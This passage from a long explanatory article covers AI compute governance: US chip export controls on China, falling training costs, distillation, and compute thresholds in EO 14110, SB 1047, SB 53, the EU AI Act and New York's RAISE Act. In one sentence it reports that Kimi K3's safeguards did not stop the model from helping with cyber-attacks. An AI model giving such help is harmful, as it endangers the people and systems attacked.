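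But Heim's reply makes the controls harder to judge, because nobody can observe what China would have built without them. It also changes what counts as success. A country that cannot serve 800 million users may still be able to run enough copies of a model for a cyber-attack or a weapons programme.

### The case against the controls

Critics argue that the controls push China to make the chips it can no longer buy. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips spread faster as the controls tightened, and that developers adapted their models to them. The German broadcaster DW links the chip shortage to China's focus on open models built with "good enough" technology. Analysts now expect domestic chips to supply 90% of the Chinese market, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic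 market*. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, names Huawei and Cambricon as the likely winners.

American companies have lost sales because of the chip limits. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the licence requirement of April 2025. When Washington allowed the chip again that July, Beijing restricted its import. China evidently wanted independence from American suppliers even when they were willing to sell, which weakens the argument that more exports would keep China dependent.

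Relaxing the controls could still greatly increase China's supply. IAPS estimates that the January 2026 rule would allow up to 890,000 H200s or similar chips into China, raising its processing power by over 250% compared with what it would otherwise have in 2026. That implies a baseline of around 350,000 H100-equivalents. The same shipment would add about a third to ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million.

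Critics argue that a temporary lead in chips is valuable only if something decisive happens before China catches up. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, identifies the decisive event in the current debate as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think it may be months away and could give the first country to reach it a lasting lead. Others, including Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, see it as another step in ordinary progress.

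Rhodium Group projected how many times more computing power the United States would have than China under looser and stricter policies:

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with Chinese companies renting from American providers | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls on sales, smuggling and rental | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If the critics are right that strict controls are what makes Chinese chipmaking succeed, the United States would have the same fivefold lead in 2030 under strict controls with fast Chinese growth as under looser controls with slow growth. Strict controls would have given it a larger lead in 2027 but no extra lead by 2030, at the cost of lost sales. So the critics are right that the case for controls is much stronger if very powerful AI is near.

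Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI capable of improving itself may be near. According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person, has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow from a day's work to about three months' work in two years. Rhodium Group writes that full self-improvement is not yet possible but may be approaching. None of this proves that the first country to achieve it would keep its lead, which the argument for strict controls also assumes.

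By contrast, *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that if powerful AI is near, policy on chip production comes too late because factories take years to build. In an addendum, the author accepted that export controls probably do matter. They work faster because they redirect existing chips.

### GPT-4 for $100,000

Heim's other prediction was about small developers. Sam Altman had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and Wiblin asked when an individual could train an equivalent for $100,000. That is a thousandfold reduction, or about ten halvings. Heim assumed that better algorithms halved the cost every year and better hardware every two years, which makes 1.5 halvings a year:

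10 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 6.7 years

Heim estimated seven to eight years, which meant 2030 or 2031, but said it would probably take longer because his figure for how fast algorithms improve came from image recognition, new ideas might become harder to find, and the leading laboratories had stopped publishing theirs. Memory was another obstacle. The largest models took up half a terabyte or more, while a single chip held 40 to 80 gigabytes, and memory was improving more slowly than speed. Wiblin replied that such obstacles add only a few years when costs are falling exponentially.

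Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models brings the date forward to 2028. In their estimate, better algorithms produce a halving every eight months, or 1.5 a year. Hardware adds another 0.5 a year, so ten halvings take five years. Their range for algorithms, five to 14 months per halving, gives dates from late 2026 to late 2030.

Training costs have fallen at least that fast. DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that the final training run of V3, a better model than the original GPT-4, took 2.8 million H800-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That excludes salaries and earlier experiments. Heim thought GPT-4's final run had cost perhaps less than half of the $100 million, so the comparable figure is $50 million at most. A ninefold fall in 21 months is about 1.8 halvings a year, slightly faster than Heim assumed.

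In August 2025 OpenAI released a much smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training it took a little over 200,000 H100-hours, which would cost roughly $450,000 at the same price. The model almost matches the original GPT-4 on a broad multiple-choice exam and is far better at mathematics, though it knows fewer facts and often needs to reason at length before it answers. It fits in 16 gigabytes of memory. If training costs halve twice a year, a model like it would cost under $100,000 to train by the end of 2026, more than three years ahead of Heim's date.

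That price excludes the engineers, the data and the failed attempts, as well as the stronger models that OpenAI used to train the small one, so $100,000 alone would not be enough for an individual to do the same.

### Followers and leaders

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of gains in efficiency, an access effect that helps followers and a performance effect that helps leaders. Because both occur together, large developers can keep discovering new abilities first even as older ones spread. They conclude that governments should watch the largest developers closely and use the time before an ability spreads to prepare defences.

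Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, shorten that time. Heim's $100,000 forecast was for training a model from scratch, but someone who downloads a model pays nothing for training. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Defenders therefore have months to prepare, rather than the years one would expect from training costs alone.

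Kimi K3 shows both effects. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot announced it would publish the model's weights within two weeks of its release, and that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyber-attacks. But the leading closed models were much better at finding ways into computer systems, so defenders who had access to them kept an advantage. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fill the memory of about 20 H200s, so most hobbyists could not run it, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could.

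Abilities also spread through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Heim pointed to an early case in 2023, when researchers cheaply improved Meta's LLaMA with answers from an OpenAI model. He thought distillation could bring a developer close to the stronger model but probably not past it. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites analysts who thought greater efficiency also helped explain China's progress.

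Nobody outside those companies knows how much they gained. In scaling01's data, Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025. Large-scale distillation could explain this, as could the advantage of following someone who has already shown what works, or both. Chip controls do little to prevent distillation, since the developer of the stronger model does the expensive computing. But a company that depends on distillation has to wait for that developer to release something worth copying. If American laboratories keep their best models to themselves for longer, their lead over Chinese rivals could grow even if the supply of chips stays the same.

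Leading companies can also hold on to the performance effect by keeping their methods secret. Heim told Wiblin and Harris that laboratories had begun to do this. A secret method lets a company do more with its chips, while its rivals gain nothing until they learn it. Even then, rivals with fewer chips can do less with it.

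## What became of compute thresholds in law?

Legislators in the United States and Europe adopted the compute threshold that Heim described in 2023, but not the licences he attached to it. He had imagined that developers would need permission to train a model above the threshold, and again to release it. Under the laws now in force, a developer that crosses the threshold has to notify a regulator, test the model or publish a safety plan, but doesn't have to wait for approval. These laws give almost no role to cloud providers, which Heim wanted to do much of the oversight.

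### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, four months after Heim's interview. Companies had to tell the government if they were using, or planning to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. The order did not require any tests, but Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that a company with none to report would have looked irresponsible. No developer had officially reported reaching the 10²⁶ threshold by July 2024. A lower threshold of 10²³ applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

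One part of the order resembled Heim's registry of chip owners. Anyone who acquired a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and size. In H100s, that is:

10²⁰ ÷ (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 chips

Heim had suggested 5,000. The order also did not specify numerical precision, and an H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so 50,000 chips might have been enough to reach the threshold.

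The order also required the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models. Heim and Janet Egan had proposed a similar "know your customer" scheme in 2023. In January 2024, BIS published a draft rule that would have required American providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The remote-access rule of November 2026 revived part of the idea, mainly for Chinese customers.

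### SB 1047 and the veto

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. According to Global Relay's *Newsom vetoes historic California AI safety bill*, it also covered fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning cost over $10 million and took 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

In 2024 the two main tests, 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, set almost the same threshold. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 would need about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour. As computing became cheaper, the cost of 10²⁶ operations would have fallen below $100 million, and the cost test would then have raised the threshold without a new law.

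Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. It would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked the developer's compliance each year, but the developer would have judged whether the model was safe to release.

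SB 1047 came closer than any other bill to Heim's proposal for cloud providers. It would have required the operator of a large cluster to identify any customer renting computing power that "would be sufficient to train a covered model", as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. The operator would also have had to ask what the computing power was for, keep records and be able to cut the customer off. But the bill defined a large cluster by the same 10²⁰ operations per second as the executive order. A cluster of that size could train a covered model in about a month, while the operator of a cluster half as large, which could do it in two months, would have had none of these duties.

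Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.

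AlphaFold 2, which took little compute to train, supports his point about specialised models. That is a reason to add rules for such models, but it doesn't show that the largest models need none. Heim and Koessler argue that most AI regulation should not depend on training compute. They would regulate a hiring tool, for example, according to how employers use it.

### Europe's presumption

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold is among the most capable and therefore poses "systemic risk", meaning risk that could spread widely through the European market. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

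The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. The Commission may therefore learn about a model before it exists, as Heim wanted, but cannot refuse permission to train it.

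A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, but not by arguing that its safeguards have removed the risk. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, based on criteria such as its size, training data, abilities and number of users. Heim and Koessler note that the Act presumes a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 European businesses have registered to use it.

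The guidelines also define training compute. Developers must generally count all computation that contributes to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even data they throw away. They can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger model from which they distilled the new one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b shows how much this can matter. Its training took 200,000 H100-hours, or about 3 × 10²³ operations if the chips ran at 40% of top speed. That is roughly a seventieth of the estimate for GPT-4, which it almost matches on a broad exam.

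Developers may choose how to estimate compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. Checking their figures is harder. In a study for the Commission, published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, consider comparing different estimates, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters as ways to do this. The Act does not require cloud providers to report what developers rent, although their bills would be an obvious check.

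Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change the 10²⁵ threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the threshold as still in force in September 2026.

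### California again, New York and Congress

Exactly a year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It has no cost test, but it reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a report when it releases a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. SB 53 omits SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and its duties for operators of computing clusters.

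The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also covered models distilled from them at a computing cost above $5 million, which would have closed a gap that the European guidelines leave open. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

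In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025 that developers put any model above 10²⁶ operations through a federal testing programme before releasing it. Licensing has since become more prominent. The news site Transformer reported in December 2026, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. This requirement is close to the second of Heim's licences. Two other major proposals would also let the government block dangerous models, but none of the three has become law.

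### Which models cross the lines?

For most language models, anyone who knows the model's size and the amount of training data can estimate its training compute:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count.

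| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7 × 10²³ | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

The estimate for DeepSeek-V3 agrees with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported, if its chips ran at a third of their top 16-bit speed. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which used only a third of the compute needed to reach the EU's threshold, so the Commission would have had to designate such a model individually.

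Under European rules, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, that much compute would cost about $18 million at $2 per H100-hour. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original compute, so most modified versions fall far below the limit.

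All four models are now old, and many newer ones are larger. In July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, one model available in Europe had officially crossed 10²⁵ operations, and outside estimates added a few more, including GPT-4. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵. It also estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released that February, had passed 10²⁶. Companies rarely publish these figures any more, so outside counts are rough. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above the European threshold and 81 above the American one by the end of 2028.

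### Is compute a good enough filter?

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds for the limited purpose of deciding which models to examine. They would base most safeguards on what the examination finds. Models trained with more compute usually make fewer prediction errors, models that make fewer errors are usually more capable, and more capable models usually pose more risk. Each link is imperfect, so compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". But a regulator can estimate compute easily before training begins, and outsiders can check it. A threshold also exempts developers who can't afford large models.

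This plan is more modest than Heim's licences, and the European law follows it fairly closely. Most large developers have signed the Commission's code of practice, under which they should define levels of risk by what a model can do and choose safeguards to match.

The best-known critique is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere. Hooker argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. She writes that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other figure, and that the laws defined the measurement so loosely that developers could easily get round the thresholds. She also cites small models that beat much larger ones, such as Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B.

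Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters as the small Llama model but took only about five times as much compute to train. Falcon still performed worse, so Hooker is right that more compute does not guarantee a better model. However, both models used far less compute than either legal threshold, so comparing them reveals little about whether the thresholds pick out the most capable models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

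Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that thresholds give developers another reason to use less compute. They probably do, but avoiding a safety report is a small incentive compared with the tens of millions of dollars a company already saves by training a large model more efficiently.

Hooker's argument against a fixed number is harder to answer, because regulators have reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it. Suppose a regulator in March 2023 had wanted to cover every model at least as capable as one trained with 10²⁵ operations. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the regulator would by now have had to lower the threshold almost fiftyfold, to about 2 × 10²³. The Commission treats 10²³ as typical of a model with only a billion parameters, so the regulator would have to oversee a great many developers.

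A regulator who cares only about the most advanced models should raise the threshold instead. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk supports this, since it refers to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the European Commission says this does not mean a fixed level of ability. But the threshold has stayed at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which now cost roughly $14 million in rented chips. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary, according to its *General FAQ*.

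Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, along with an index of several risk measures. Heim and Koessler also discuss a moving threshold, perhaps a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. This would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but it would exempt older models from oversight even if they remained dangerous. That would be acceptable only if society had learned to defend itself against them.

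### Models that think for longer

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Such models become more capable when developers train them for longer after pre-training, the initial training on text, and when the finished model does more computing for each answer.

Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training, because later stages usually added about 1% to the total. They thought those stages were unlikely to improve a model as much as several generations of growth in compute would. This was wrong, at least in mathematics. OpenAI reported that o1, which was trained to reason, solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, against 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, a much larger model without the reasoning training, solved 37%. In July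 2025 xAI indicated that it had used about as much compute for Grok 4's reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, as for its pre-training.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that reasoning models might escape the European threshold unless officials read the words "used for its training" very broadly. The Commission did read them broadly in guidelines published five months later, and SB 53 explicitly includes reinforcement learning. The guidelines and SB 53 therefore account for reasoning models' extra training better than Heim and Koessler's method would have.

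Neither legal threshold counts the computation a model uses after release. Ansari suggests that an ability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately might need only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but if they are roughly right, a developer could stay below both thresholds and use more computation to run the model instead. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* likewise concludes that rapid growth in the computation used to run models could undermine training thresholds.

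Heim and Koessler argued that some such improvements work better on larger models, so the developers with the most training compute should stay ahead. They also suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin. The first point helps a regulator who wants to find the leading developers, but not one worried about a fixed level of ability, since a smaller model can now reach that level by using more compute when it answers.

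Heim's 2023 proposals for cloud providers could have filled part of this gap, because heavy use of a reasoning model requires many chips. Ansari rates 20 ways of overseeing models in use and finds that commercial providers already have the technical basis for 15 of them. None would be adequate against a powerful state running its own model.

### Counting money instead

Heim and Koessler considered several replacements for compute. Tests of a model's abilities are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them before the model exists, and proving that a model lacks an ability is hard. "Effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms, would require a regulator to know how efficient each developer's secret methods are. The number of users indicates how widely a failure could spread, but it is known only after release.

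Another option is to regulate companies rather than models. In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested that duties might apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research and development. A company could not escape such a rule by splitting its work among several smaller models or shifting computation from training to use, and auditors already know how to check spending.

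SB 53's revenue test is a weaker substitute, because a developer can build a powerful model before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised billions of dollars without a product. If it trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations while its revenue was below $500 million, California would require it to report serious incidents but wouldn't require it to publish a plan for preventing them.
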